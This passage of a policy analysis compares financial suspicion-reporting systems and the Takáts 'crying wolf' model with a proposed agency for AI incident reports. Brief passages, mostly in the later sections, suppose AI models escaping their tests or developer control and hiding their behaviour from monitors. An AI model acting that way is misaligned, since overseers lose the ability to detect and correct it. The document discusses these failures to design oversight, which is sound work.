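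| A report that nobody investigates further | European Union, 2006–2014 | About 90% of suspicion reports |
| A report the FIU processes but does not forward | Switzerland, 2019 | About 50% of processed reports |
| A report that leads to no charge | | No reliable total |

The rows cover different countries and types of report, so multiplying them together would not give a meaningful overall rate.

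### Reports that agencies investigate or forward

The most widely quoted figure comes from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Its *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) used data from national FIUs and found that agencies investigated only about 10% of suspicion reports further, a share unchanged since 2006.

The 10% figure combines very different systems. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands received about two-thirds of the EU's reports at the time. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, a lower standard than suspicion, and the Dutch FIU then decides which ones are suspicious. In the United Kingdom, police can search the reports themselves, so a report may help an officer without anyone recording an investigation. More than 1,600 British officials were using the newest search system by May 2026 (National Crime Agency, 2026). The European average is therefore weak evidence of what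 share of reports a country with a narrower trigger would investigate.

Switzerland's rate is much higher, at about half of the reports processed or about 26% of the number received. In 2019, Swiss firms filed 7,705 reports, and the FIU processed 4,074 reports and forwarded 2,024 to law enforcement, according to Swissinfo's *Record year for money laundering tip-offs* (2020). Another 6,095 were waiting at the end of the year, including thousands from earlier years, and some of those presumably also deserved forwarding.

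The Swiss FIU forwarded 1,375 cases to prosecutors in 2025. This figure can be compared with the one for 2024 but not the one for 2019, because a case can combine several reports. Cases rose by 31.5% from 2024 while reports rose by 39.3%, so the number of cases forwarded per 1,000 reports fell from about 69 to about 65. In Germany, the FIU passed on fewer analytical reports while the number of reports it received grew by 41%.

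These declines could mean that the additional reports were weaker, or that the agencies lacked the staff to examine them. There is evidence for both in Switzerland. MROS noted that the reports it received had become less substantial. It has the equivalent of about 57 full-time staff, and Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-money laundering office overwhelmed by surge in reports* (2025) says that the office could no longer handle the volume. If an agency published only its forwarding rate, outsiders could not tell which problem it had.

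### Reports that nobody opens

The best measurement of how many reports go unopened covers reports of cash transactions. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined FinCEN's access records for the more than 167 million such reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies had opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's search portal.

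Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems, where FinCEN does not track its use. GAO obtained access records for some of these systems and combined them with the portal's records for fiscal 2023. In that year, agencies opened between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the reports filed since 2014, which is less than 3%. That share is lower than the portal's 5.4% because it covers one year of searching instead of ten.

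Records of which reports were opened can overstate or understate how many were used. They can overstate use because the IRS system logs a report as opened whenever it appears on a page with other information about a person, even if the investigator ignores it, and because the portal lets a user download up to 5,000 reports at once. They can understate use because an investigator can read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it, which leaves no record. GAO also left out intelligence agencies. Correcting for these problems seems unlikely to raise the share from 5% to more than half.

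Suspicion reports probably prove useful more often than cash reports. Financial institutions recorded structuring in suspicion reports more than 900,000 times a year between 2019 and 2023. Agencies opened reports citing structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times in each year from 2019 to 2022. Some of those views were repeat visits or concerned older reports, so the figures don't show that agencies read half of the reports. But the ratio of views to reports is still roughly ten times the ratio for cash reports. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that cash reports largely reflect lawful activity, which makes them less relevant to police.

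A higher threshold would eliminate many of the unread reports. The American threshold of $10,000 dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The IRS disputes that smaller reports are worthless. In nearly half of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000, and the median amounts in the reports it used were $12,000 to $12,543. A reporting threshold of $72,880 would have eliminated those reports. The IRS figures do not show whether the investigations would have failed without them.

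### Reports that become useful years later

Defenders of financial reporting object that follow-up soon after filing is the wrong test, because a report can become useful years later. They see the database more as a record for investigators to search than as a stream of tips to act on as they arrive. Suppose a bank reports a customer in 2019 and nobody acts on it. In 2025, detectives investigating a drug ring learn the customer's name, search the database and find an account they did not know about. Any measurement made before then would have counted the report as a false positive.

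GAO's records allow a partial test of this argument. Agencies opened 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine. These figures cover different groups of filing years, but they suggest that late use adds roughly a third to the three-year figure. By the end of 2023, agencies had still opened fewer than 8% of the 2014 reports through the portal. The argument may be much stronger for suspicion reports, for which GAO gave no comparable series.

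The database looks more useful when researchers start with investigations and look back for reports. For most IRS criminal investigations, the database has a report on the main subject, though only 11.7% of investigations start from one. Suspicion reports started 89.3% of that 11.7% and cash reports started 9.2%, so about 10% of all the investigations began with a suspicion report and about 1% with a cash report. The Cato Institute (2026), which criticises the reporting system, says cash reports started 9.2% of all investigations, apparently mistaking a share of the 11.7% for a share of the total.

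FinCEN also publishes figures from the FBI. The middle column shows how many of each programme's active investigations are linked to a suspicion or cash report, and the last column shows how many suspicion reports included the programme's subjects in fiscal 2025.

| FBI programme | Active investigations linked to a report | Suspicion reports including its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and organised crime task forces | 47.6% | 2,173 |
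| Complex financial crime | 38.8% | 14,167 |
| Transnational organised crime (groups designated as terrorist) | 32.8% | 1,166 |
| Public corruption | 27.4% | 1,990 |
| International terrorism | 15.1% | 636 |

The share of FBI investigations linked to a suspicion report ranges from a seventh to nearly half, with the task forces at the high end. The last column adds up to about 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the 4.8 million filed that year. A critic of reporting could accurately cite the 0.4%, and a defender could accurately cite the task forces' share. But the 0.4% leaves out other agencies and future cases, and a link to an investigation does not show that the report helped.

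One charge may also depend on many reports. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal 2025, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, or about 440 reports per case. These were showcase prosecutions, so ordinary cases probably use far fewer. Still, they suggest that dividing charges by reports would undervalue a system in which investigators combine many small pieces of information.

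Reports may also have an effect when nobody reads them. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports, and many said this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways, such as when a bank notices structuring. If that is right, some of the benefit of a threshold comes from the threat of a report, which cannot be measured by counting how often reports are accessed.

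### Australia's figures on use

Australia reports mainly on how its intelligence is used. AUSTRAC says that 65% of its 507 intelligence products in 2024–25 led to outcomes, and that its intelligence affected the work of 80% of stakeholders.

That year, 4,801 users ran 10 million searches, an average of about 2,100 each, or eight or nine every working day. This is good evidence that officials regard the database as an ordinary tool, but it does not show how often they found anything. Some of the searches may be routine checks on every name in a case.

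The 65% figure is a share of AUSTRAC's products, not of the reports it receives. It represents about 330 products in a year when firms filed 452,951 suspicion reports. Dividing one number by the other would not give the share of reports that proved useful, because one product can draw on many reports and partner agencies can use reports without any product. The 65% figure also groups all "outcomes" together, without separating convictions from lesser results.

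An earlier AUSTRAC briefing, which seems to cover the year to June 2024, listed 435 products, 5,331 users and 10 million searches. If it does cover that year, the number of products then rose by 17% in a year when suspicion reports rose by 19%, so AUSTRAC's output roughly kept pace with the flow of reports, unlike Germany's. The number of users fell by 10%.

American agencies made even more searches, 63.9 million in fiscal 2025. Only 2.5 million of these went through FinCEN's own search tool, and the rest took place in systems that agencies had connected to the data. IRS criminal investigators made 3.9 million searches, although they open only a few thousand investigations a year. That is roughly a thousand or more searches per investigation, so many of the searches must be automated or exploratory.

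### Surveys of the people who search

Officials who use the reports generally find them useful. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to FinCEN's data about cash reports, and 197 replied. GAO estimated that 96% of agencies had used cash reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47% searched them as standard practice in every case.

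The same agencies also told GAO what they would have done without cash reports. An estimated 90% could have used suspicion reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. For bank records, the figures were 91% and 51%. Asking about alternatives is more informative than asking whether reports are important, because a source can be important only because it is the easiest to reach. The answers suggest that many agencies could manage with fewer cash reports, though some would lose time.

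FinCEN's own survey was similarly positive. About 1,400 users of its search tool responded in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who query the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. At least 86% said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. But FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that it has not checked whether nonrespondents differ from respondents. Frequent users have more reason to answer, and an official who tried the tool and gave up may never have seen the survey. GAO had already found FinCEN's surveys unreliable as a measure of performance.

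### Use, benefit and cost

A search that finds a report shows that the report was used. To justify the system, a government would also need to know what the report added and whether that was worth what firms and agencies spent producing it.

The IRS reports a conviction rate of 98% and an average sentence of 42 months in its cases with filings. These figures would be more persuasive alongside results from similar cases without filings. The high share of subjects with a report also needs a comparison group, because many of the people tax investigators pursue run cash-heavy businesses, which generate cash reports whether or not they are honest.

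The United Kingdom has done more than most countries to estimate the value of its reports. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) used a national database of asset recovery cases to estimate that suspicion reports helped deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36% of all assets denied. Police might have found some of that money without the reports.

British firms can also ask for a defence against a money laundering charge before going ahead with a suspicious transaction, which gives the authorities a chance to stop it. They made 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, and the assets denied reached a record £382.6 million, or about £6,600 per request, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). These requests are the clearest financial example of a report with an immediate use, because officials must decide whether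 to act before the money moves. But money that is denied still has to be recovered, and even the record total is small beside the £100 billion that the Home Office thinks might be laundered through the country each year.

The cost of reporting is hard to separate from other compliance costs. Egan and Heim's figure of $40.7 billion for American compliance in 2022 covers much more than reporting, including identity checks, some of which banks might do anyway to avoid fraud. The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance in 2017 and employed more than 14,000 people to do it. Dividing the $2.4 billion by the number of suspicion reports they filed gives $3,750 per report, or about $94,000 for each report that led to an inquiry. Both figures are too high, because the money also paid for customer checks, sanctions screening and more than five million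 cash reports.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) studied 11 banks of different sizes and found that their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. The sample was too small to estimate a national total.

The IRS says that cases with filings led to more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution between fiscal 2023 and 2025. FinCEN presents the same sums as averages, so they may be yearly. Even if so, they total about 40% of what the 19 institutions spent in 2017. The money recovered through this one agency would therefore not cover the system's cost by itself. This doesn't show that the system loses money, because the comparison leaves out every other agency's results and the value of prison sentences and prevented attacks.

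Usefulness is hard to measure partly because few agencies keep the necessary records. GAO estimated that 13% of American law enforcement agencies track their use of cash reports. Of the 23 that explained how, two described tracking anything about results. The IRS was unusual in having a figure. Between 2020 and 2022, about 35 of its cases a year began with a cash report, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had to report annually on what filings contribute to cases, but its second report contained no outcome figures specifically for cash reports.

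The Home Office also says that a robust assessment of its overall progress against economic crime is "currently challenging". It lacks direct measures of several aims and cannot always tell what causes a trend or what would count as a good result.

No country appears to measure how many of its investigations would have failed without the reports. Countries also don't seem to know how much crime the threat of reporting prevents, or how many serious crimes involved money that passed through banks without being reported. Without those figures, nobody can calculate whether the system's benefits exceed its costs.

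### Measurements for an AI agency

An AI agency would receive far fewer reports than financial agencies do and could track every one. It could record who read each report, what they did as a result, and whether anyone in government already knew about the event. Noting prior knowledge would take almost no effort at the time, and would let the agency compare what the government knew with and without the report, which financial agencies find hard to reconstruct later.

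The agency would need its own definition of a useful report, such as one that led the developer to fix a fault, led officials to warn a victim or another developer, or prompted a change in the rules. Criminal charges would be a poor test because most of the events covered by the AI laws are not crimes. The agency could also ask developers how many internal alerts they had dismissed and examine a random sample of those alerts. Bank examiners already review some decisions not to report, and for AI such reviews would be one of the few ways to discover incidents that a developer had wrongly dismissed.

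Percentages would be unreliable with so few reports. If three of 20 reports led to some action, the observed rate would be 15%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. For the first few years, short accounts of what each report led to would be more informative. California's annual summaries of incident reports could include them.

The argument about later searches applies only partly to frontier AI. A financial database is valuable because an obscure name can reappear years later among millions of others, but few frontier developers are obscure. Old AI reports would be more useful for recognising the same failure at different companies, such as models escaping their tests by the same method, so descriptions of what went wrong would matter more than the companies' identities.

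Event reports could be worth requiring even if few of them prove useful. If a report costs *c* to write and handle, and a useful one prevents harm worth *B* on average, the benefits exceed the costs when the share of useful reports is greater than *c/B*. With a cost of $50,000 and a benefit of $100 million, one useful report in 2,000 would cover the cost. Bank reports usually concern smaller harms, so either a larger share must be useful or each report must cost much less. For AI, the result depends heavily on *B*, and nobody yet has a record of prevented harms from which to estimate it.

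## Predicting over-reporting, under-reporting and false alarms

An American bank that fails to report a money launderer may be fined. If it reports an honest customer, it loses only some staff time, because no regulator punishes a needless report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses this imbalance to explain how heavier fines can produce more reports and fewer prosecutions.

### How fines can make reports less informative

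Takáts's model follows a single payment, which is either legitimate or part of a laundering scheme. The bank can spend money to examine the payment and get a private signal of whether it is suspicious or ordinary. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to report the payment, and the government decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

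The model assumes that a short report cannot convey how strongly the bank's staff suspected a payment, so the government knows only whether the bank reported it. It also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct how the payment looked at the time. The government therefore cannot punish a bank for reporting a payment that looked ordinary.

A bank will report an ordinary-looking payment anyway if

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report.

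In an invented example, suppose one payment in 100 is laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, examining a payment costs $1 and reporting it costs $100. Of 1,000 payments, 108 will look suspicious, and nine of those are laundering. Among the 892 that look ordinary, one is laundering. The government concentrates on the payments more likely to be laundering, so suppose it learns the truth about 74% of the payments the bank reports and 1% of those it doesn't. Each ordinary-looking payment that the bank doesn't report then carries about a one in 89,000 chance of a fine. If the fine is above $8.9 million, a $100 report costs the bank less than the expected fine.

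| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Share of laundering the government proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $15,000 | Examines nothing | 0 | 9% |
| $131,000 to $8.9 million | Reports what looks suspicious | 108 | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 9% |

A bank that reports every payment gives the government no more help in choosing targets than a bank that reports none. In both cases the government has to spread its effort across all 1,000 payments. Reporting everything is worse overall, because the bank also pays for examinations and reports that achieve nothing.

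Fines between $15,000 and $131,000 give no stable result. When the bank reports nothing, the government investigates every payment a little, which makes a fine likely enough that the bank starts reporting to avoid it. Once the bank reports, the government mostly stops looking at unreported payments, and the same fine becomes too weak to keep the bank reporting.

Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines because, he argues, banks are informants rather than criminals. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. Every needless report takes attention from the others, and a fee makes the bank pay for some of that harm. In the example, raising the cost of a report from $100 to $200 would double the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changed banks' behaviour without raising their average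 costs. A third proposal is a "safe harbor", under which supervisors would promise not to fine a bank for some period if it had a good reporting record.

Counterintuitively, the model implies that fines should be lower if laundering becomes more harmful, as it seemed to after the attacks of 2001. The government will investigate more cases, so a bank that misses one is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it.

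### Evidence for and against the model

In the United States, fines and reports rose together. Takáts notes that FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious transactions grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined.

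The decline in prosecutions is weak evidence, because prosecutors had other reasons to change their priorities after 2001. A 2005 complaint from FinCEN is more relevant to the model. The agency feared that banks had come to see filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Filing mainly to avoid a penalty is called *defensive reporting*. FinCEN did not say how many reports were defensive, and counting them would be difficult because banks have no reason to label them.

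Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These results are compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that more pressure improves results up to a point, and they suggest that the Italian banks had not reached that point. Inspections also differ from a fine for one missed launderer because an inspector can ask how the bank examines payments.

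In the model, reports only help an agency choose what to investigate. But investigators also search reports for names they already have, and even a large number of needless reports on other people barely affects those searches. Defensive reporting should therefore do more damage to an agency that looks for new leads than to one that mainly answers investigators' queries.

The model also does not apply to threshold reports, as Takáts points out. An examiner can check afterwards whether a bank reported each large cash deposit, so a heavy fine gives the bank no reason to report anything else. The rise in filing after the Bank of Boston's 1985 penalty involved threshold reports, since the bank had failed to report about $1.2 billion in cash that it exchanged with foreign banks. The episode shows that a penalty can make firms file, but not that it makes their reports less informative.

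### The largest penalties were for missing reports

Regulators have imposed their best-known penalties on banks that reported too little.

| Bank | Penalty | Main reporting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, Australia (2018) | A$700 million | 53,506 late cash reports |
| Westpac, Australia (2020) | A$1.3 billion | More than 19.5 million late or missing transfer reports |
| TD Bank, United States (2024) | About US$3.1 billion | Most transactions never monitored for suspicion |

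Commonwealth Bank failed to report certain cash deposits made through a new type of machine for almost three years because its reporting software did not pick them up. Westpac's failures mostly involved incoming payments from a few foreign banks. In both cases the law required almost no judgment from the bank about what to report, and a single system fault caused thousands or millions of missed reports. The threat of a fine can prevent such failures only indirectly, by persuading banks to test their systems.

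The Australian penalties work out to about A$13,000 per report for Commonwealth Bank and A$67 per report for Westpac. Both settlements also covered other failings, so neither figure is the penalty for a missing report alone. But the figures differ so much that a bank can learn little from past cases about the penalty for its next missing report.

TD Bank is the more troubling case for anyone relying on fines. Prosecutors said that its American business left about 92% of transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between 2018 and 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank knew of weaknesses but held down spending on compliance. In Takáts's model, a bank stops examining payments only when fines are low, but American fines were already high. Managers most likely thought a penalty was improbable or far off, which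 would weaken the deterrent effect of even a $3 billion fine.

Australia has the same problem among smaller firms. The wealth managers that filed nothing in 2025 belong to a sector in which 92% of firms claimed to have no high-risk customers, according to AUSTRAC's *Unacceptable blind spot*. AUSTRAC also found that many local branches of foreign banks regarded their whole business as low risk. A firm that thinks it has no risky customers doesn't look for them and so has nothing to report, which means these firms may not be hiding anything.

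AUSTRAC responded by identifying firms that filed fewer reports than their business would suggest, then supervising and educating them. According to AUSTRAC's *Our regulatory priorities 2026-27* (2026), suspicion reports from payment platforms then rose by 77%, and their reports of possible child sexual exploitation rose by 264%. Reports from mutual banks, which their customers own, rose by 37%. The increase in exploitation reports suggests that the platforms had been missing serious crime, though AUSTRAC does not say what share of these reports proved useful.

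### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Takáts predicted that technology would make reports cheaper and that this would lead to more needless ones. To illustrate the cost, he cited FinCEN's estimate that a compliance officer needed between half an hour and three hours to complete a report. A language model can draft one in seconds. If the cost of a report in the earlier example fell from $100 to $1, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $89,000 instead of $8.9 million. At ten cents, no fine would work, because any fine high enough to make the bank examine its payments would also make it report all of them.

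AUSTRAC seems to have encountered an early form of this problem. In December 2025, its officials were reported to have met several banks to urge more careful use of AI in writing suspicion reports, and to have privately reprimanded one large bank. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it* quotes Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, as warning that "the more data you’ve got, there's a problem of noise". Miller was concerned that banks might submit large numbers of reports just to avoid penalties. The account of the meetings relies on unnamed people in the industry, and nobody has published a count of AI-written reports, so this evidence does not show that AI caused the 19% rise in Australian suspicion reports in 2024–25.

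AUSTRAC's stated aims moved in the same direction during 2026. In *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing prepared for a parliamentary hearing in February, the agency said it had offered ministers a plan to reduce "the volume of reports that contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". In the year to June 2027, it aims to improve the quality of suspicion reports and plans to work with firms whose reports are consistently poor. The year before, it concentrated on firms that filed too few.

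AUSTRAC's *Updated suspicious matter reporting reference guide* asks firms not to write in capital letters, because capitals make names harder for its text-analysis software to recognise, and tools that measure tone may classify them as shouting. If software both writes and sorts the reports, a larger volume need not overwhelm the agency, but sorting cannot add information to them. A report that a bank's software wrote because a payment matched a pattern may contain only what AUSTRAC could have found in its own transfer data.

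### FinCEN's attempts to reduce low-value filing

American officials have tried to reduce filing by changing what banks believe the rules require. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators published answers to four common questions, without changing the law.

FinCEN (2025) explained that a cash transaction close to the $10,000 reporting threshold is not by itself a reason to file a suspicion report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the threshold. The bank also does not have to record why it decided not to file. This matters for Takáts's argument because a bank that felt obliged to justify every decision not to file might find it quicker to file.

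The other two answers concerned customers whom a bank had already reported. In October 2000, FinCEN had suggested reporting continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, banks and examiners came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again after each report. Under the timetable that FinCEN later recommended, a bank that spotted the activity on day 0 would file its initial report on day 30 and another on day 150, so one customer could account for three or four reports in the first year. Under the 2025 answers, banks could rely on their ordinary monitoring instead. The suggestion had produced extra reports for 25 years without ever becoming a rule, and a new agency's guidance could have the same effect.

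In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change that would let institutions concentrate their compliance programmes on higher-risk customers and activities. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains that a bank with a properly established programme would generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures" in carrying it out. FinCEN also conceded that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late October.

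This comes close to Takáts's advice to lower fines. A bank that missed one launderer would have less to fear, while one that left most of its transactions unmonitored, as TD did, could still face a severe penalty. However, the proposal doesn't change the rules on suspicion and cash reports, which K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* lists among the areas still needing reform. Banks would also still face no penalty for needless reports. FinCEN's latest yearly count ends in September 2025, before any of these steps, so nobody yet knows whether they have reduced filing.

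### Developers reporting on themselves

Unlike a bank reporting a customer, an AI developer that reports a dangerous event bears the consequences itself. In Takáts's model, the cost of a report could then rise from $100 to millions of dollars, and the danger would be too few reports rather than too many.

Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $20 million in legal fees and lost business. A penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, would not by itself make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to find out. At the European maximum, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 4% chance of discovery would be enough if the Commission imposed the full amount. Developers have other reasons to report, since hiding an incident can damage a company more than the incident itself and many employees would refuse to help hide it, but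 an agency should not assume these reasons will always outweigh $20 million.

The usual remedies for defensive reporting would do harm here. Lower fines would weaken the deterrent to concealment, and a fee would discourage reports that the agency badly wants. A safe harbor could help, but only if it protected developers from some of the consequences of the events they report. Takáts's version protects a bank from fines for events it missed, which would not help a developer deciding whether to admit something it already knows.

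An agency can also learn about concealed incidents from insiders. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses paying rewards to people who give authorities valuable information about severe breaches of money laundering rules inside financial institutions. Rewards may suit AI better than banking because a few dozen engineers may know about a serious incident that no outside record would show, and any one of them could report it to the agency.

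Rewards do nothing about incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed, and the AI laws, unlike the banking model, give developers an advantage if they monitor badly. In Takáts's model, a bank pays the fine for a missed launderer whether or not it examined the payment, so it gains nothing by refusing to look. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report and fewer deadlines to miss. To remove that advantage, the law would have to require monitoring and let officials penalise a failure to monitor.

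Even a well-intentioned developer can miss things. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in the system one leading developer used to monitor its own AI agents. The failures at Commonwealth Bank and Westpac suggest how an ordinary gap like this could last for years while the company believed it had nothing to report.

A financial agency can find firms that report unusually little by comparing them with similar firms. AUSTRAC (2025) set out to identify those whose business and exposure to risk suggested that they should be reporting regularly. An AI agency would have perhaps 15 frontier developers to compare, and one that reported nothing might just be more careful than the rest. The agency would learn more from inspections. The Italian study gives some reason to expect that inspections would lead to more reports, including useful ones, although Italian banks report on their customers, while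 AI developers would be reporting on themselves.

### Where a flood could come from

Developers also hold information about other people, and in reporting it they would be in much the same position as banks. Companies already use software to scan users' conversations for requests about weapons, hacking or other crimes. If a law required them to report suspicious users, a needless report would embarrass the user but do the developer almost no harm, while failing to make a necessary one could lead to a fine and terrible publicity after an attack. Takáts's model would then apply almost unchanged.

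AI companies could flag a very large number of conversations. If a company handled two billion conversations a day and its software flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 7.3 million a year, compared with 4.8 million suspicion reports from all American financial institutions. Language models could write a fluent explanation of why each one might be serious.

AI agents create another large stream of records. A developer may run many thousands of them on its own work, and each can take hundreds of actions an hour. Software that flags actions outside an agent's instructions will pick up many harmless ones, such as opening the wrong folder. If the trigger for reporting is vague, such as a "materially increased" risk, a cautious lawyer might advise sending all of these to the agency, especially if the fine for failing to report is heavy. A developer could also conceal an embarrassing incident without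 breaking the law, by describing it briefly in one of hundreds of such reports.

The same company might send too many reports about its users and minor faults but too few about its own worst failures, so a single scale of penalties for both would be a mistake. Heavy penalties make sense for failing to file a compute report or hiding an event that the law lists, because officials can check afterwards whether the duty applied. For reports that depend on judgement, officials could penalise poor monitoring overall but forgive a reasonable decision not to file.

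A more detailed reporting form would also help. Needless reports do so much damage in Takáts's model because the government cannot tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. An AI agency could require the developer to state how serious the event might be, how confident it is and what it has already ruled out. Developers would have some incentive to mark every report as minor, so officials would need to check those ratings against how serious each event turned out to be.

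### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a careful developer that had no wish to hide events or over-report them would send mostly false alarms if serious events were rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose monitoring software at all the frontier developers flags 10,000 events in a year, of which 10 are serious. Staff review the flagged events and report 90% of the serious ones (the detection rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate).

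The staff report nine of the 10 serious events and about 500 (5%) of the 9,990 harmless ones. The agency therefore receives about 509 reports, with a precision of 9/509, or just under 2%. The staff have judged 95% of the harmless events correctly, but there are 999 harmless events for every serious one, so most reports are still false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, there would be about 50 false alarms among 59 reports, and precision would rise to about 15%.

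The 5% assumption is not extreme, since the large American banks surveyed in 2018 filed about four reports for every 100 alerts.

Suppose an analyst works 1,600 hours a year and needs 20 hours to review each report on an AI event, including reading logs and questioning the developer. The last column of the table applies the same 20 hours to American suspicious activity reports.

| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms | US suspicion reports, fiscal 2025 |
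|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 509 | 59 | 4.8 million |
| Analyst hours | 10,180 | 1,180 | 96 million |
| Full-time analysts | 6 or 7 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Hours per serious event reported | 1,131 | 131 | Unknown |

If an AI agency received 509 reports, only 2% of them warranted, seven analysts could read them all thoroughly. Reading bank reports as thoroughly would take 60,000 people, more than any government would hire. Even at one hour each, reading them all would take 3,000 analysts, more than four times AUSTRAC's entire staff. A financial agency must leave most reports to software or later searches, so some reports of real crimes remain unread.

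Writing the reports also takes banks a lot of time. At FinCEN's older estimate of half an hour to three hours per report, 4.8 million reports would take 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours, or the work of 1,500 to 9,000 people.

AI reports differ from bank reports in their stakes as well as their volume. If an analyst costs $100 an hour, each report costs $2,000 to review, and at a precision of 2% the agency spends about $113,000 for every real problem it learns about. The cost would be the same for bank reports at the same precision. That is cheap for a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control, but expensive for a typical case of someone laundering a few thousand dollars. The agency can therefore tolerate low precision in AI reports because there are few of them and a real one may matter a great deal.

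The conclusion fails if the number of flagged events grows. In the example of two billion conversations a day, reporting 5% of the flagged ones would produce 365,000 reports a year, about as many as Germany's FIU receives. Spending 20 hours on each would require about 4,600 analysts. The agency would have the same problem as FinCEN, and the reports about users could delay its response to the few reports about escaped models. Separate channels for the two kinds of report would reduce that risk.

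It also fails if officials have to do something burdensome about each report before they know whether it is real. If every report led the developer to suspend a model for a day, 500 false alarms a year would mean more than one suspension a day. False reports about users harm people who have done nothing wrong. Takáts mentions that an American bank once reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for suspected money laundering. Most chatbot users could not call on lawyers and journalists as Dole could.

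Analysts might also become careless. At a precision of 2%, they would see about 55 false alarms for every serious event, and an analyst who had just closed 50 harmless cases might not spend 20 hours on the next one. An agency could guard against this by having two people review a random sample of closed cases.

The weakest assumption is the 90% detection rate. A model that hides its behaviour, or a method of escape that nobody has seen before, could be much harder to recognise than a harmless fault. If staff reported only three of the 10 serious events, the agency would still receive about 503 reports instead of 509, so its workload would look normal. Precision would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%, but with so few real cases, officials could easily attribute the drop to chance. To measure detection, officials would need to know about some events in advance. For example, they could have outside testers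 stage incidents inside a developer's systems and count how many the developer reports.

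## Building the agency that receives and analyses reports

Most bank reports go into a financial intelligence unit's database without an analyst reading them first. The unit's main technical task is therefore to store reports so that somebody can find the right one later. An AI agency would need some of the same systems. But it would receive few enough reports about dangerous events to read them all, so it would need a different kind of staff.

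### Filing in a fixed format

FinCEN has required most filers to report electronically since July 2012. A large bank's computers send thousands of reports in one batch, while a firm that seldom files types each one into an online form. In its 2006 plan for transfer reports, FinCEN also proposed to let an employee upload a prepared file and to accept copies of a bank's existing payment messages instead of new reports. The American Bankers Association wanted banks to send raw data and FinCEN to clean it up, but FinCEN thought it unreasonable to accommodate every format.

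A suspicion report combines fixed fields with free text. The fields hold facts that software can compare, such as a date of birth, an account number or an amount. FinCEN treats some fields as critical, and the filer must complete these or tick a box marked "unknown". The bank explains its suspicion in the free text, which can run to 20,000 characters.

FinCEN's software tests each report against a set of rules. It sends a badly formatted batch back to the bank, but accepts a report with smaller faults, such as an invalid postcode, and tells the bank to correct them. Each accepted report gets a number, which the bank quotes if it later amends the report. The checks find only errors visible in the report itself, so they miss mistakes such as a clerk entering another customer's account number.

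Australian firms file through the AUSTRAC Online website. AUSTRAC introduced new forms for suspicion and cash reports on 1 July 2026 to improve the quality of its data. Newly regulated businesses had to use them immediately, but those already regulated have until 30 March 2029 to change their systems, so AUSTRAC must handle two versions of each form for almost three years. An AI agency with 15 developers to consult could revise its form much faster. It would probably need to, because it would have based the first version on very few incidents.

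### Searching, matching and tracing links

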